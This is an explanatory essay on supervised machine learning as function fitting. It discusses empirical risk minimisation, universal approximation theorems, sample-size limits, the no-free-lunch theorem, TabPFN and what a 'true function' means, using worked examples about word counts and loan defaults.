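# Supervised machine learning as function fitting, and what it assumes about features, targets and data

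## What it means to describe learning as fitting a function

Supervised machine learning produces a prediction rule from past cases whose answers are known. For example, a bank has files on old loans and knows which borrowers repaid, and a postal service has images of handwritten digits and knows which digit each image shows. A computer program uses such records to produce a rule that guesses the answer for a new case from its details. Textbooks describe this as function fitting. In their description, an unknown function links the observable details of a case to its answer, and learning means finding a good approximation to that function. This description is compact and lets researchers use a large body of mathematics, but its notation makes it easy to overlook the assumptions it makes about the world.

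### Cases, features and targets

A chapter on supervised learning in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* opens with a table that lists eighteen articles from a discussion website and what one user did with each. Four columns record whether the author was known, whether the article started a new thread or followed up an old one, whether it was long or short, and whether the user was at home or at work. A fifth column records whether the user read the article or skipped it. Each row is a case. The first four columns are features, the recorded properties used to make a prediction, and the fifth is the target, the thing to predict. The eighteen complete rows are the training data. Two further rows have all four features but a question mark in place of the target, and the task is to predict the missing values. In practice, a modeller usually also leaves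 some cases with known targets, called the test data, out of the fitting and uses them afterwards to score the predictions.

The target here, reading or skipping, is a category, so this task is classification. When the target is a number, the task is regression. The same chapter defines a feature as a function that takes a case and returns a value, so every case has exactly one value for every feature before any learning starts.

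Every learning method chooses from a limited set of functions, called its hypothesis class, such as all straight lines or everything that a particular neural network can compute as its weights vary. It ranks these functions using a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction is. The usual loss for numbers is the squared difference, and a common one for categories is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The modeller chooses the loss, and that choice affects which prediction is best. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2009) show in *Overview of Supervised Learning*, a chapter of their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, that the best prediction for a group of similar cases is their average target value under squared loss and their median under absolute loss. The average and median can differ widely for a lopsided quantity such as income.

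A rule generalises if it predicts well on cases not used to fit it. It overfits if its agreement with the training data does not carry over to such cases. For example, the nearest neighbour method gives each new case the target of the most similar training case. It makes no errors on its own training data, even if the targets were decided by coin flips, because every case is its own nearest neighbour. Hastie and colleagues ran it on 200 simulated points in two classes and then compared methods on 10,000 fresh points. Because they had written the simulation, they could also work out the best possible rule, which still made mistakes because the classes overlapped. Irreducible error is the error that remains for a given set of features, however good the function. Bousquet writes in lecture slides on *Statistical Learning Theory* that there is "no way to detect" overfitting from the training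 data, so one needs extra data to check.

The standard reason to expect a function that does well on held-back cases to do well on next year's is the assumption that all cases, past and future, come independently from one fixed probability distribution, the data-generating distribution. An online teaching text, *Theoretical Framework*, relies on this assumption to connect error on the available data with error on unseen data, and the theorems that make the connection do not apply without it. The text's heading for the assumption, "Probability as an Auxiliary Technicality", therefore understates its importance.

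### The formula and the rule for choosing

Hastie and colleagues write the framing in one line:

Y = f(X) + ε

In the additive error model Y = f(X) + ε, X stands for the features, Y for the target, and f for the target function. The error term ε averages out to zero and does not depend on X. It collects everything else that affects Y, including unmeasured variables and mistakes in measuring Y itself. The aim is "to find a useful approximation" to f, written f̂ and pronounced "f-hat", which need not recover f exactly. The model itself is also described as only a useful approximation to the truth.

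Their chapter reaches f by two routes. One starts from the formula and treats it as a statement about how the data arose. The other starts from the joint distribution of X and Y and picks a loss. With squared loss, the function with the smallest expected loss is

f(x) = E(Y | X = x)

which reads: the average of Y among all cases whose features equal x. On this second route f is a summary of a distribution, and it exists whenever the averages do. If the formula is true, the two routes arrive at the same function. If it is false, the second still delivers something, and much of the argument over whether there is a "true function" turns on which of the two a speaker has in mind.

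One could compute those averages directly, by collecting cases with the same features and averaging their targets. This works with one or two features and a lot of data, but it breaks down with ten. Hastie and colleagues calculate that if ten features are spread evenly over their ranges, a neighbourhood that holds 1 per cent of the cases must span 63 per cent of the range of every feature, so the cases being averaged are hardly similar. Learning therefore needs a hypothesis class and a rule for picking a function from it.

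The rule is empirical risk minimisation. Call the hypothesis class G, a candidate function g, and the loss L. The quantity one would like to make small is the risk, the expected loss over the whole data-generating distribution:

R(g) = E[ L(Y, g(X)) ]

Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows the distribution. So one replaces it with the average loss over the n training cases:

R̂(g) = (1/n) × [ L(y₁, g(x₁)) + L(y₂, g(x₂)) + … + L(yₙ, g(xₙ)) ]

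and chooses the g in G for which R̂(g) is smallest. That choice is f̂. Lecture slides titled *Empirical risk minimization* separate the questions this raises. How hard is it to find the minimum? That is a matter of optimisation. How far is the chosen function from the best one in G? That is a matter of estimation, and it depends on how much data there is. And how far is the best function in G from the best function of all? This last gap is the approximation error, and it is the only one of the three that the famous universal approximation theorems address.

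If G contained every function, the rule would be useless, because infinitely many functions pass through all the training points, and so have zero empirical risk, but differ wildly everywhere else. We therefore have to restrict G, and Hastie and colleagues acknowledge that the grounds for doing so lie outside the data. A restriction can single out one solution, but then, they write, "the ambiguity has simply been transferred to the choice of constraint." A method's inductive bias is the set of assumptions that make it prefer one function to another that fits equally well.

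Poggio and Girosi (1989), in *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning*, give a telephone directory as the limiting case. It maps names to numbers, but no quantity of entries helps anyone guess the number for a new name. Prediction works when the mapping has some regularity, and the weakest regularity they propose is smoothness, meaning that small changes in the input produce small changes in the output. Smoothness is an assumption about the world that is usually reasonable in physics but needs checking case by case when the mapping concerns people.

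### Ten words and a straight line

An example small enough to check by hand comes from critics of the framing. Schindler, Klumbytė and Fuller (2025), in *Situated Bayes*, introduce a special issue of the journal *Computational Culture*, and they use the text of the issue as their data. Each case is a word. The feature X is the number of times the word occurs in the issue, and the target Y is the number of articles that contain it. They took the ten most frequent words in the nine other articles, leaving aside filler words such as "the", and fitted a straight line by least squares, that is, by empirical risk minimisation with squared loss and straight lines as the hypothesis class. The result was

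f̂(X) = 0.016 × X + 4.206

They print the counts for three of the ten words, and the line's predictions for those are easy to work out.

| Word | Occurrences (X) | Articles (Y) | Predicted articles | Y minus prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| machine | 132 | 7 | 6.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| people | 139 | 6 | 6.4 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| probability | 331 | 8 | 9.5 | −1.5 | 2.3 |

For "machine" and "people" the line misses by less than one article, which is respectable. For "probability" it predicts that the word appears in 9.5 articles, when there were only nine to appear in. Nor is this an extrapolation to some exotic new case, since "probability" was one of the ten words that the line was fitted to. (The caption to their graph gives a slope of 0.018 and an intercept of 3.979, probably from another draft, since they counted words while the articles were still changing in peer review.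 That line predicts 9.9.)

The arithmetic is correct, but least squares used only ten pairs of numbers, which don't include the fact that Y counts articles and that there were only nine. The line therefore predicts more than nine articles for any word that occurs more than about 300 times. It also predicts 4.2 articles for a word that occurs once in the whole issue, although such a word can appear in only one. The ten most frequent words are not representative of the vocabulary, so a line fitted to them can't be assumed to fit the rest.

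Function fitting can work in this case with a better hypothesis class than straight lines. Someone who knew what Y was would have chosen a curve that starts near zero and levels off at nine. But that choice requires an understanding of the target that the fitting procedure could not have supplied.

The second model in the same article illustrates the point again, unintentionally. Schindler and colleagues refit the data by Bayesian methods, which produce a range of plausible lines instead of one and require the modeller to state beforehand which slopes and intercepts seem likely. They reasoned that the intercept must be positive, because a word that occurs in the issue occurs in at least one article, and they chose a starting distribution for it that favours values near zero. The average slope was 0.030 and the average intercept 1.065. The model took account of the lower limit on Y but not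 the upper limit, so the averaged line predicts that "probability" occurs in about eleven articles in an issue that has only nine. As they argue, showing hundreds of possible lines is more honest about uncertainty than showing one, but the model still allows only straight lines.

They chose the example to illustrate a principle and claim no scientific value for it, and ten words prove nothing about machine learning in general. They object instead that a single line through the points makes the pattern seem more authoritative than it is, since no function made the writers use words as they did. Whether that is an objection to function fitting in general depends on what f was supposed to be.

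### Where the framing came from

The fitting rule, least squares, is much older than computers. Adrien-Marie Legendre published it in 1805, in an appendix to a work on the orbits of comets. Carl Friedrich Gauss published it in 1809 and said he had used it since 1795. Stigler (1981), in *Gauss and the Invention of Least Squares*, tentatively concluded that Gauss probably did have it first but failed to communicate it to his contemporaries. An astronomer fitting an orbit already knew the form of the function from the theory of gravitation and had to estimate only a few numbers. The error term, ε, represented errors of observation, which were small and plausibly random. Machine learning applies the same formula where no theory supplies the form of f, and where ε has to account for everything about a case that nobody recorded.

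Classification also came to be treated as function fitting in the second half of the twentieth century. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when fitted functions generalise, dates from the late 1960s. *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999), written by one of the field's founders, says the theory remained purely theoretical until the 1990s. The overview treats pattern recognition, where the answer is a category, and regression, where it is a number, as the same problem with different losses.

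Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991) describes the learning problem with three components. A generator produces inputs from a fixed but unknown distribution. A supervisor returns an output for each input, according to a second distribution that is also fixed and unknown. A learning machine can implement a certain set of functions, and the problem is to choose the one that best approximates the supervisor's responses. Vapnik concluded that learning "corresponds to the problem of function approximation." The supervisor itself need not follow a function. It may return different outputs for the same input, as long as both distributions stay fixed.

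Vapnik also worked out when to trust a low training error. It depends on the number of cases relative to the capacity of the hypothesis class, measured by the largest number of points that its functions can sort into two groups in every possible way. Training error is a good guide to error on new cases when there are many cases per unit of capacity, but when there are few, even a training error of zero guarantees little. The paper's test problem was reading digits from US mail, with 9,709 training images and 2,007 test images. A neural network trained by plain empirical risk minimisation misread 5.1 per cent of the test digits. The best refinement reduced this to 3.3 per cent, compared with roughly 2.5 per cent for people.

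The theory covers less than its name suggests. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing Vapnik's book on the subject, admired it as an account of statistical inference but pointed out that it doesn't explain how anyone arrives at the class of admissible hypotheses or the representation used to express them. The problem in the ten-word example lay in those choices.

Neural networks came to be described as function fitting at about the same time, although their vocabulary of neurons and training suggested a brain more than a curve. Poggio and Girosi argued that a network is a notation for a function built out of simpler functions, and remarked that many neural networks "should be called Non-Neural-Networks". They treated learning from examples as the problem of reconstructing a surface from scattered measurements of its height. Collecting the examples gives a look-up table, and generalising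 means estimating the height between the measured points. Hastie and colleagues, who use the phrase "function-fitting paradigm", adopt this geometrical view and concede that it is less glamorous than talk of learning. It is still the standard account, and Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) begin their definition of the field in *Explainable AI needs formalization* by saying that machine learning "is concerned with learning functions from data".

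### Two neighbouring tasks

Fitting a function for prediction is different from estimating what would happen if somebody changed something, though the two are easy to confuse. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán et al., 2018) divides the scientific uses of data into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction. Causal questions need counterfactual prediction, which means predicting how things would have gone had the world been different. The ten words show why ordinary prediction isn't enough. Suppose an editor wants to know what would happen if they added the word "probability" a hundred times to an article that already contains it. X would rise by 100 and the fitted line's prediction would rise by 1.6 articles, but the number of articles containing the word would stay the same. The slope describes how the two counts vary together across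 words, whereas the editor is asking about the effect of changing the count for one word.

The same confusion can harm patients in medicine. Haufe and colleagues consider a model that predicts death in intensive care, and warn against using it to decide which treatments to change. They construct a case in which one feature, X₁, equals the target minus a second feature, X₂, which on its own carries no information about the target. The best model adds the two features to recover the target exactly, giving X₂ as much weight as X₁. Yet changing either feature would not change the target, so the model is useless for choosing what to do.

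Two possible states of the world can produce exactly the same distribution of observable data but differ in the quantity one wants to know, such as the effect of a drug. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (Sosa and Betancourt, 2026) gives a short proof that no procedure can then converge on the right answer in both cases, however much data it gets, because the data look alike in both. Telling the two apart takes an experiment or a further assumption, rather than more data of the same sort or a larger model.

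Describing a distribution is another task close to function fitting. A census table is a description, and so is the full list of ten words with their counts, which leaves nothing to predict. Schindler and colleagues knew every count in their data, so their exercise became a prediction task only because they asked for a relationship that would hold beyond the observed words. A fitted function also gives less information than a full description. It gives one number for each x, typically an average, while a full description would give the spread of Y around that average and any separate peaks in its distribution. The distinction is not sharp, because when the target is a category, the fitted function often gives the probability of each category given the features, which is already part of the distribution.

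Sosa and Betancourt observe that the instruction "predict Y from X" does not specify the population, how far ahead to predict, whether anyone will intervene in the meantime, the loss, or how the result will be used. A modeller who fits a function answers all of these questions, if only by default.

### Four assumptions in one line

Y = f(X) + ε describes the world only if four further things are true. The function must exist, in a sense strong enough for the use made of it. The features must be properties that can be recorded as values and that mean the same thing from one case to the next. The target must measure what one wants to know, not just something that usually accompanies it. The data must be draws from one fixed distribution, so that past cases resemble future ones, including any that the predictions themselves have altered. A low error on test data is weak evidence for most of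 these conditions, because the test cases normally come from the same records as the training cases, with the same features and target, and so share their flaws.

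## What the universal approximation theorems prove

A straight line could not level off at nine articles, so the ten-word example needed a better hypothesis class. Neural networks form a class broad enough to contain a close match for every continuous curve. Mathematicians proved several versions of this result from the late 1980s on. People often cite these universal approximation theorems to justify treating neural networks as all-purpose function fitters, but the theorems concern only the approximation error.

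### The theorem and its conditions

The simplest networks that the theorems cover have a single hidden layer. Each unit in that layer multiplies the features by weights, adds a constant (the threshold) and passes the sum through a fixed function σ, the activation function. The output is a weighted sum over the units. With N units,

g(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + α₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + α_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, took σ to be any continuous function that tends to 0 far to the left and to 1 far to the right, typically an S-shaped curve. Every feature is a number between 0 and 1. Cybenko proved that for every continuous function f of such features, and every tolerance ε above zero, some N and some choice of weights give

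|g(x) − f(x)| < ε for every possible x

Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, independently proved a similar result for every non-decreasing σ with those two limits, including any σ that has jumps.

"Continuous" means that f has no jumps. Many institutional rules do have jumps. For example, a pension may start on a person's 65th birthday. If f goes from 0 to 1 at a cut-off and σ is continuous, then g must be off by at least a half somewhere near the cut-off, as an example in Hornik (1991), *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, shows. This matters little in practice. Both 1989 papers also give a weaker guarantee for functions with jumps, that the network comes within the tolerance everywhere except on an arbitrarily small set of inputs.

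The guarantee also holds only on a bounded region. S-shaped units flatten out far from the origin, so no finite sum of them stays close to x² along the whole number line. A network that closely matches f for incomes up to 100,000 may be wrong by any amount at an income of 1,000,000.

Each input is a list of numbers with a fixed, finite length. A 28 by 28 pixel image can be represented as 784 brightness values. A person can be represented only after somebody has decided which numbers to record, and two people with the same numbers get the same output.

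Cybenko put no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights. Both may depend on f and the tolerance.

Later work relaxed the condition on σ. Hornik showed that any continuous, bounded and non-constant σ will do, and concluded that universality comes from the layered architecture and not from a particular activation function. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) proved in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* that, for any σ that is piecewise continuous and bounded on bounded intervals, the networks are universal if and only if σ is not a polynomial. This result covers ReLU, the function max(0, z), which is very common in modern networks but is unbounded, so the earlier theorems don't apply to it.

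Polynomials fail because adding units doesn't raise the degree. If σ(z) = z², every unit computes a quadratic, and any sum of units is still a quadratic, which can bend only one way. A network can also fail because it lacks thresholds. Leshno and colleagues give the example of σ(z) = sin(z). Without thresholds, every sum of such units is antisymmetric around zero, so none comes close to the cosine, which is symmetric.

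### Building a curve from steps

The original proofs use functional analysis, but *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, a chapter of the online book Neural Networks and Deep Learning, explains the main idea with pictures. For one feature x between 0 and 1, a single unit computes σ(wx + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the standard S-curve. As w grows, the curve steepens, and at w = 1000 it is practically a vertical step from 0 to 1 at x = −b/w. Setting b to −400 puts the step at 0.4, and −600 puts it at 0.6.

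If we multiply the step at 0.4 by 0.8 and the step at 0.6 by −0.8, then add the results, we get a function that is 0 up to 0.4, 0.8 between 0.4 and 0.6, and 0 after 0.6. Two units therefore make a bump whose position and height we can choose.

A row of bumps can approximate a curve such as f(x) = x² between 0 and 1. We can divide that range into five equal intervals and give each a bump as high as f at the interval's midpoint, so the heights are 0.01, 0.09, 0.25, 0.49 and 0.81. If the steps are perfectly sharp, this ten-unit network is off by at most 0.19, at x = 1. With fifty intervals and a hundred units, the largest error falls to about 0.02.

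The theorem assumes that f is continuous, so f barely changes within a narrow enough interval, and that the region is bounded, so finitely many such intervals cover it. A more jagged f or a tighter tolerance requires narrower bumps and therefore more units.

The chapter describes the result as a lookup table. With several features, each bump becomes a tower over a small box of feature values, and the chapter adds a second hidden layer to build these towers. The table grows quickly as features are added, since dividing each feature into ten intervals gives 100 boxes for two features and ten billion for ten.

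### What "universal" runs together

When people call neural networks universal, they may have any of four claims in mind:

- a good approximation to f exists within the class;
- some good approximation is small enough to build;
- training will find it;
- the function that training finds will be right on cases outside the training data.

The theorem proves only the claim about existence, as most of its discoverers said. Cybenko wrote that his paper had "focused only on existence" and suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". Leshno and colleagues noted that their paper did not concern learning.

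The bump construction shows that a good approximation exists without showing how to learn one from data. Setting the heights of the bumps requires knowing f, but a modeller has only some targets for some cases, often with errors. No theorem about how rich a class of functions is can establish how well a method predicts targets it has not seen. Hornik and colleagues proved that a network with n hidden units can exactly match any targets at n distinct points. With one unit per subscriber, such a network could reproduce Poggio and Girosi's entire telephone directory and still be no use for finding a new subscriber's number.

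But Hornik and colleagues went further, concluding that because the networks are universal, any failure in applications must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relationship between input and target. "Inadequate learning" here has to include everything from an optimiser that gets stuck to a sample that is too small or unlike the cases of interest. When the cases are people, there is usually no deterministic relationship, because two borrowers with identical files can behave differently. A network can still approximate the average target for each x, but the irreducible error remains. The list also omits targets that measure the wrong thing, because a network that fits such a target perfectly counts as a success.

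### How many units

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, supplied the best-known answer to Cybenko's question about size. One can write a well-behaved function as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Barron's constant C adds up the strengths of these waves, each multiplied by its frequency, so it is small for a gently varying function and large for one that oscillates a lot. If the inputs lie within distance r of the origin, then some network with N units has an average squared error of at most

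(2rC)² / N

For instance, with r = 1 and C = 5, the bound is 100/N, so 10,000 units are enough for a squared error of 0.01. The number of features, d, does not appear in the formula.

Barron compared this with older methods such as polynomial or spline expansions, which fix their terms in advance and adjust only the weight on each. With N terms and d features, the squared error of any such method cannot shrink faster than about N^(−2/d) for some functions in the same class. With twenty features, cutting the error to a tenth then takes ten billion times as many terms, whereas by Barron's bound a network needs only ten times as many units. Networks have the advantage because training can move and reshape their units to suit the function.

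The number of features, d, can still matter because C can depend on it. Barron pointed out that C is often exponentially large in d, and that ordinary smoothness guarantees a finite C but not a moderate one. The paper also lists many functions whose C grows only in proportion to d or its square root, and shows that operations such as adding and composing functions in the class produce functions that are also in it. Barron thought this made the class suitable for science and engineering, where people often build functions this way. But computing C requires knowing f, which is unknown for loan repayment.

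### Finding the weights

Barron avoided the explosion in the number of units but not in computation. He noted that nobody knew of an algorithm that provably finds accurate networks for this class in time polynomial in the number of features.

The obstacle is the shape of the training loss. The loss for a straight line is a bowl with one lowest point, but the loss for a network has a complicated shape, and no general method finds its lowest point efficiently. In practice, modellers use gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them a little in the direction that reduces the loss. Kohler (2025), in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression*, reviews proofs that gradient descent can reach the global minimum of the training loss when the network is large enough. Kohler adds that in earlier work with Adam Krzyżak, the resulting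 networks predicted badly on new data. Minimising the training loss therefore doesn't guarantee good predictions on unseen cases.

### How many cases

Averaging similar cases breaks down with ten features because the data become too sparse, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, worked out its cost for any method whatever. Let s measure the smoothness of f. With s = 1, the change in f between two points is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them, and higher values of s roughly count how many derivatives f has. With n training cases and d features, the best squared error that any method can guarantee over all functions of that smoothness shrinks like

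n^(−2s/(2s+d))

(Stone measured the error without squaring it, which halves the exponent.) The rate is minimax, meaning that it describes the best method's error on the least favourable function. Ignoring the constants, one can set the rate equal to 0.1 and solve for n.

| Features | Cases needed if s = 1 | Cases needed if s = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 13 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 20 | 100,000,000,000 | 1,000 |

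The constants are unknown in practice, so the table is not suitable for planning a study, but the number of cases needed does grow this quickly with the number of features. With twenty features and only the weakest smoothness assumption, the method needs more than ten times as many cases as there are people alive. A larger network does not reduce that number, because the limit applies to every method, but stronger assumptions about f do, by the amount shown in the column for s = 5.

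Smoothness is only one such assumption. Another is that f is a sum of functions of one feature each. Stone later showed that the exponent is then the same as for a single feature, and *Factor Augmented Sparse Throughput Deep ReLU Neural Networks for High Dimensional Regression* (2022) cites this result as an example of a low-dimensional structure. A third assumption is that f belongs to Barron's class. Barron showed in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks* that a suitably sized network trained on n cases then has a squared error of order C × √((d/n) log n), in which d multiplies the error instead of entering the exponent.

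These results avoid the curse of dimensionality by assuming more smoothness as the number of features grows. Kohler observes that Barron's condition in effect requires this of f. *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) includes a calculation for a related class. If f must have d + 1 derivatives, where d is the number of features, the best rate approaches n^(−2/3) as d grows, so adding features does not slow it indefinitely.

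### Counting the functions that fit

Counting the possible functions shows why assumptions are needed, regardless of smoothness or noise. Suppose a case has four yes/no features and the target is also yes or no. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible inputs, and a function assigns an answer to each, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible functions. Suppose one of these is the true function, and a modeller sees the correct answers for ten of the inputs. Six inputs remain, so 2⁶ = 64 functions agree with everything the modeller has seen.

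For each of the six unseen inputs, 32 of the 64 functions output yes and 32 output no, so any prediction is right for half of the functions. Averaged over all 64, every rule therefore gets three of the six right. This includes rules that look absurd, such as predicting the opposite of the answer for the most similar seen case. It also includes choosing between rules by their accuracy on held-back cases, since that is itself a rule for predicting the other six answers from the ten.

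This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem, whose general version David Wolpert published in 1996. Universality does not remove the problem. Hornik and colleagues' result on matching points implies that a network with sixteen hidden units can represent all 65,536 functions, including all 64 that still fit, so the choice among those 64 has to come from inductive bias.

Weighting the 64 functions equally, however, assumes that the six unseen answers are like coin flips, unrelated to the ten seen ones. Suppose instead that half the time the target equals one of the four features, each equally likely, and the other half it is a function drawn at random from all 65,536. If the ten seen answers all equal the feature A, no other single feature can match them, because any two features agree on only eight of the sixteen inputs. The rule "the answer is A" had a starting probability of 1/8. The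 probability that the target was drawn at random and fits the ten answers was ½ × 64/65,536, or 1/2,048. The odds are therefore 256 to 1 in favour of the simple rule, and predicting A on an unseen input is right with a probability of 99.8 per cent.

Both calculations use the same ten answers, so the assumption about which functions are common accounts for the rise in confidence from 50 to 99.8 per cent. If that assumption is wrong and the answers are coin flips, the modeller will be right half the time while reporting 99.8 per cent confidence.

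### Where the bias comes from: the case of TabPFN

In most systems, inductive bias comes from many design choices. Networks for images apply the same small filter at every position, which amounts to assuming that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Penalties on large weights favour functions that change more gradually. The starting weights and the step size of gradient descent also affect which of the many well-fitting functions it reaches. It is hard to say which functions these choices favour in combination.

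The bias is easier to see in TabPFN, a system for predicting from tables. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) describes the system. Developers train a foundation model once on a broad collection of data so that it can be reused for many tasks. TabPFN was trained on about 130 million datasets, all synthetic.

For each dataset, a program drew a random network of causes and effects, in which every variable depends on its causes through a randomly chosen function, such as a small neural network or a decision tree, with some noise added. The program then picked some variables as features and one as the target, and produced a table of cases. During training, the developers hid the targets of some rows. The model predicted the missing targets from the complete rows and the features of the incomplete ones, and the developers adjusted its weights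 to reduce the loss. After training, the weights stay fixed. A user supplies a table of known cases and some new cases, and the model returns a probability distribution for each missing target in a single pass.

This is still function fitting by empirical risk minimisation, but each training case is a whole dataset, and the fitted function takes a dataset and a new x and returns a prediction. For a given table, the prediction with the lowest expected loss weights every possible function by how often the generator produces it and how well it fits the rows, exactly as in the calculation with feature A. The generating program therefore serves as the starting distribution in Bayesian statistics. Schindler and colleagues could state their starting distribution for an intercept in a sentence, but specifying TabPFN's takes a computer program, and no short formula describes which functions it makes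 likely.

The bias works well on benchmark tables. On classification datasets of up to 10,000 rows and 500 features, Hollmann and colleagues found that TabPFN in 2.8 seconds outperformed a combination of the strongest earlier methods tuned for four hours. TabPFN was trained without any real tables, so it could do this only if real tables have much in common with random causal networks. A successor, TabPFN-2.5, raised the limits to 50,000 rows and 2,000 features in November 2025.

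The synthetic datasets do not match real ones perfectly. *Real-TabPFN* (Garg et al., 2025) continued the training on a small collection of real tables and improved accuracy on other real tables. The real tables could hardly have added anything if the synthetic datasets had already had the right mixture of functions. A single pass through the model does not check whether the user's table resembles the generator's output. Testing on held-back cases can reveal a poor match if those cases resemble future ones.

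### Why broad biases work as well as they do

Defenders of function fitting accept the counting argument but deny that it describes the problems people care about, because the functions in those problems are not drawn at random from all possible ones. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, supports them. The researchers trained standard image-recognition networks on images whose labels had been replaced with random ones. The networks still reached essentially zero training error, although random labels gave them nothing that would carry over to new images. With the true labels, the same architectures labelled new images well. Their capacity to memorise therefore did not stop them from generalising, and the difference between the two results came from the regularity of the labels.

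A single broad preference for simplicity may suit many kinds of data, in which case modellers do not need a new bias for every problem. Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning*, argue that real datasets are far more compressible than random ones and that neural networks are biased towards compressible patterns. They found that networks designed for images could also compress the labels of unrelated tabular datasets, and that language models assigned higher probability to simple sequences even before training. Their argument concerns typical datasets, so it does not guarantee that the same preference will suit a particular one.

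Kohler describes the relevant structure more exactly, following Johannes Schmidt-Hieber. Suppose f is a composition of simpler functions, each taking only K inputs, as when a formula combines two quantities, then combines the result with a third. Deep networks are compositions too, and the best-fitting network of a suitable form then has an error that depends on K rather than d. With s = 1 and K = 2, and ignoring constants again, a squared error of 0.1 takes about a hundred cases, even with twenty features. The 2022 paper on factor-augmented networks stresses a further advantage: networks can adapt to a structure nobody has identified, while older methods required the modeller to specify it beforehand.

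That result assumes a network that minimises the training loss exactly, which nobody knows how to find. Kohler's own theorem covers networks trained by gradient descent that have far more weights than there are training cases. Each consists of many small deep networks running in parallel, with suitable starting weights and step sizes. Kohler proved that the weights stay bounded during training, which limits the complexity of the functions the network can learn and prevents it from overfitting. The error shrinks almost at Stone's optimal rate.

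This partly explains why a huge network need not overfit, but not why deep learning copes with so many features, because Stone's rate still suffers from the curse of dimensionality. Kohler also notes that the same rate holds if gradient descent changes only the output layer's weights and leaves the rest at their random starting values. The proof therefore does not depend on the network learning useful intermediate features, which many people regard as the purpose of depth. Kohler calls the practical success of deep learning "still a mystery" from a theoretical point of view.

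The defenders' case rests more on experience than on proof, and experience is uneven across fields. Composition suits images, where edges form shapes and shapes form objects. It is much less clear that a teenager's school grades arise from a few simple steps applied to survey answers. A model that predicts grades poorly might lack the right bias, enough cases or the features that matter.

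## Whether there is a true function to find

Nobody has observed the f in Y = f(X) + ε, and people who write the formula can mean three different things by it.

People who speak of a function f relating features X to a target Y may mean a law, a description of the process that produces Y from X, which would still hold if somebody changed X. The theory of gravitation gave astronomers an f of this kind. They may instead mean an average, so that f(x) is the average value of Y among the members of some population whose features equal x. Such an average exists whenever the population does, but it may no longer hold if somebody changes X. In *The Role of Assumptions in Machine Learning and Statistics*, Wasserman (2015) describes a mother who notices that tall children read better than short ones, stretches her small child on a device, and is dismayed to find his reading no better. The average reading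 level at each height is real, but tall children read better because they are older. Or people may mean only a rule for turning features into predictions that doesn't approximate any underlying function.

Each reading of f needs different evidence. Reading it as a law requires a theory or an experiment to support it. *Breiman's two cultures* (2021) treats models derived from scientific theory as separate from both simple statistical models and flexible function approximators. Reading f as an average requires a sample that represents the population, while reading it as a device requires only a good record on new cases, which is all that many machine learning systems have. Schindler and colleagues object that the formula implies one universal f that algorithms can recover objectively, and that this claim gives a fitted line its authority. Their objection is sound against anyone who claims a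 law on the basis of a good record. But Hastie and colleagues' second route to f needs only averages, so it matters what kind of averages they are.

### The same borrowers, two true functions

Suppose 200 borrowers share feature A, such as a low income, and 100 of them default. If A is the only feature, f(A) = 0.5. The lender then also records feature B, such as an earlier missed payment, which splits the same borrowers into two groups of 100.

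| Features used | Group | People | Defaults | f | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | everyone | 200 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A and B | with B | 100 | 90 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| A and B | without B | 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The error variance is the average squared difference between the outcome and f. For a yes/no outcome whose probability of yes is p, it equals p × (1 − p).

Both functions are true. Half of these borrowers did default, and so did nine in ten of those with B. The measurements in the first row are all correct, so its error term comes from differences between borrowers that A can't reveal. Faulty records would add to this error. Each group's average lies 0.4 from 0.5, so the difference between the groups accounts for 0.4² = 0.16 of the variance. The other 0.09 comes from whatever else separates borrowers who default from those who don't. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman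 (2001) describes "noise" as a name for the effect of the many variables that nobody measured.

If f is an average, ε is what remains after subtracting it. The errors then average zero by construction, so the formula always holds. The stronger version, in which ε does not depend on X, is an empirical claim, and it is false here. Among borrowers with B, the error is +0.1 for nine in ten and −0.9 for the rest, while in the other group the signs are reversed.

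The average also depends on the population. Suppose borrowers in another town behave exactly like these, with and without B, but three quarters of the low-income borrowers there have B. In that town, f(A) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If a lender in each town records only A, the two will arrive at different functions, each correct for its own town.

Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2023), in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, a guide for Swiss actuaries, warn that the features in general do not determine Y. A modeller must therefore choose which summary of Y to predict, such as the mean or a quantile, and a loss that suits it. One of their examples uses the final costs of 82,017 workers' compensation claims, where some very expensive claims raise the mean far above the median. An insurer needs the mean, because premiums have to cover the total. A model trained on absolute loss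 would estimate the median, so even if its estimates were accurate, premiums based on them would be too low to cover the claims.

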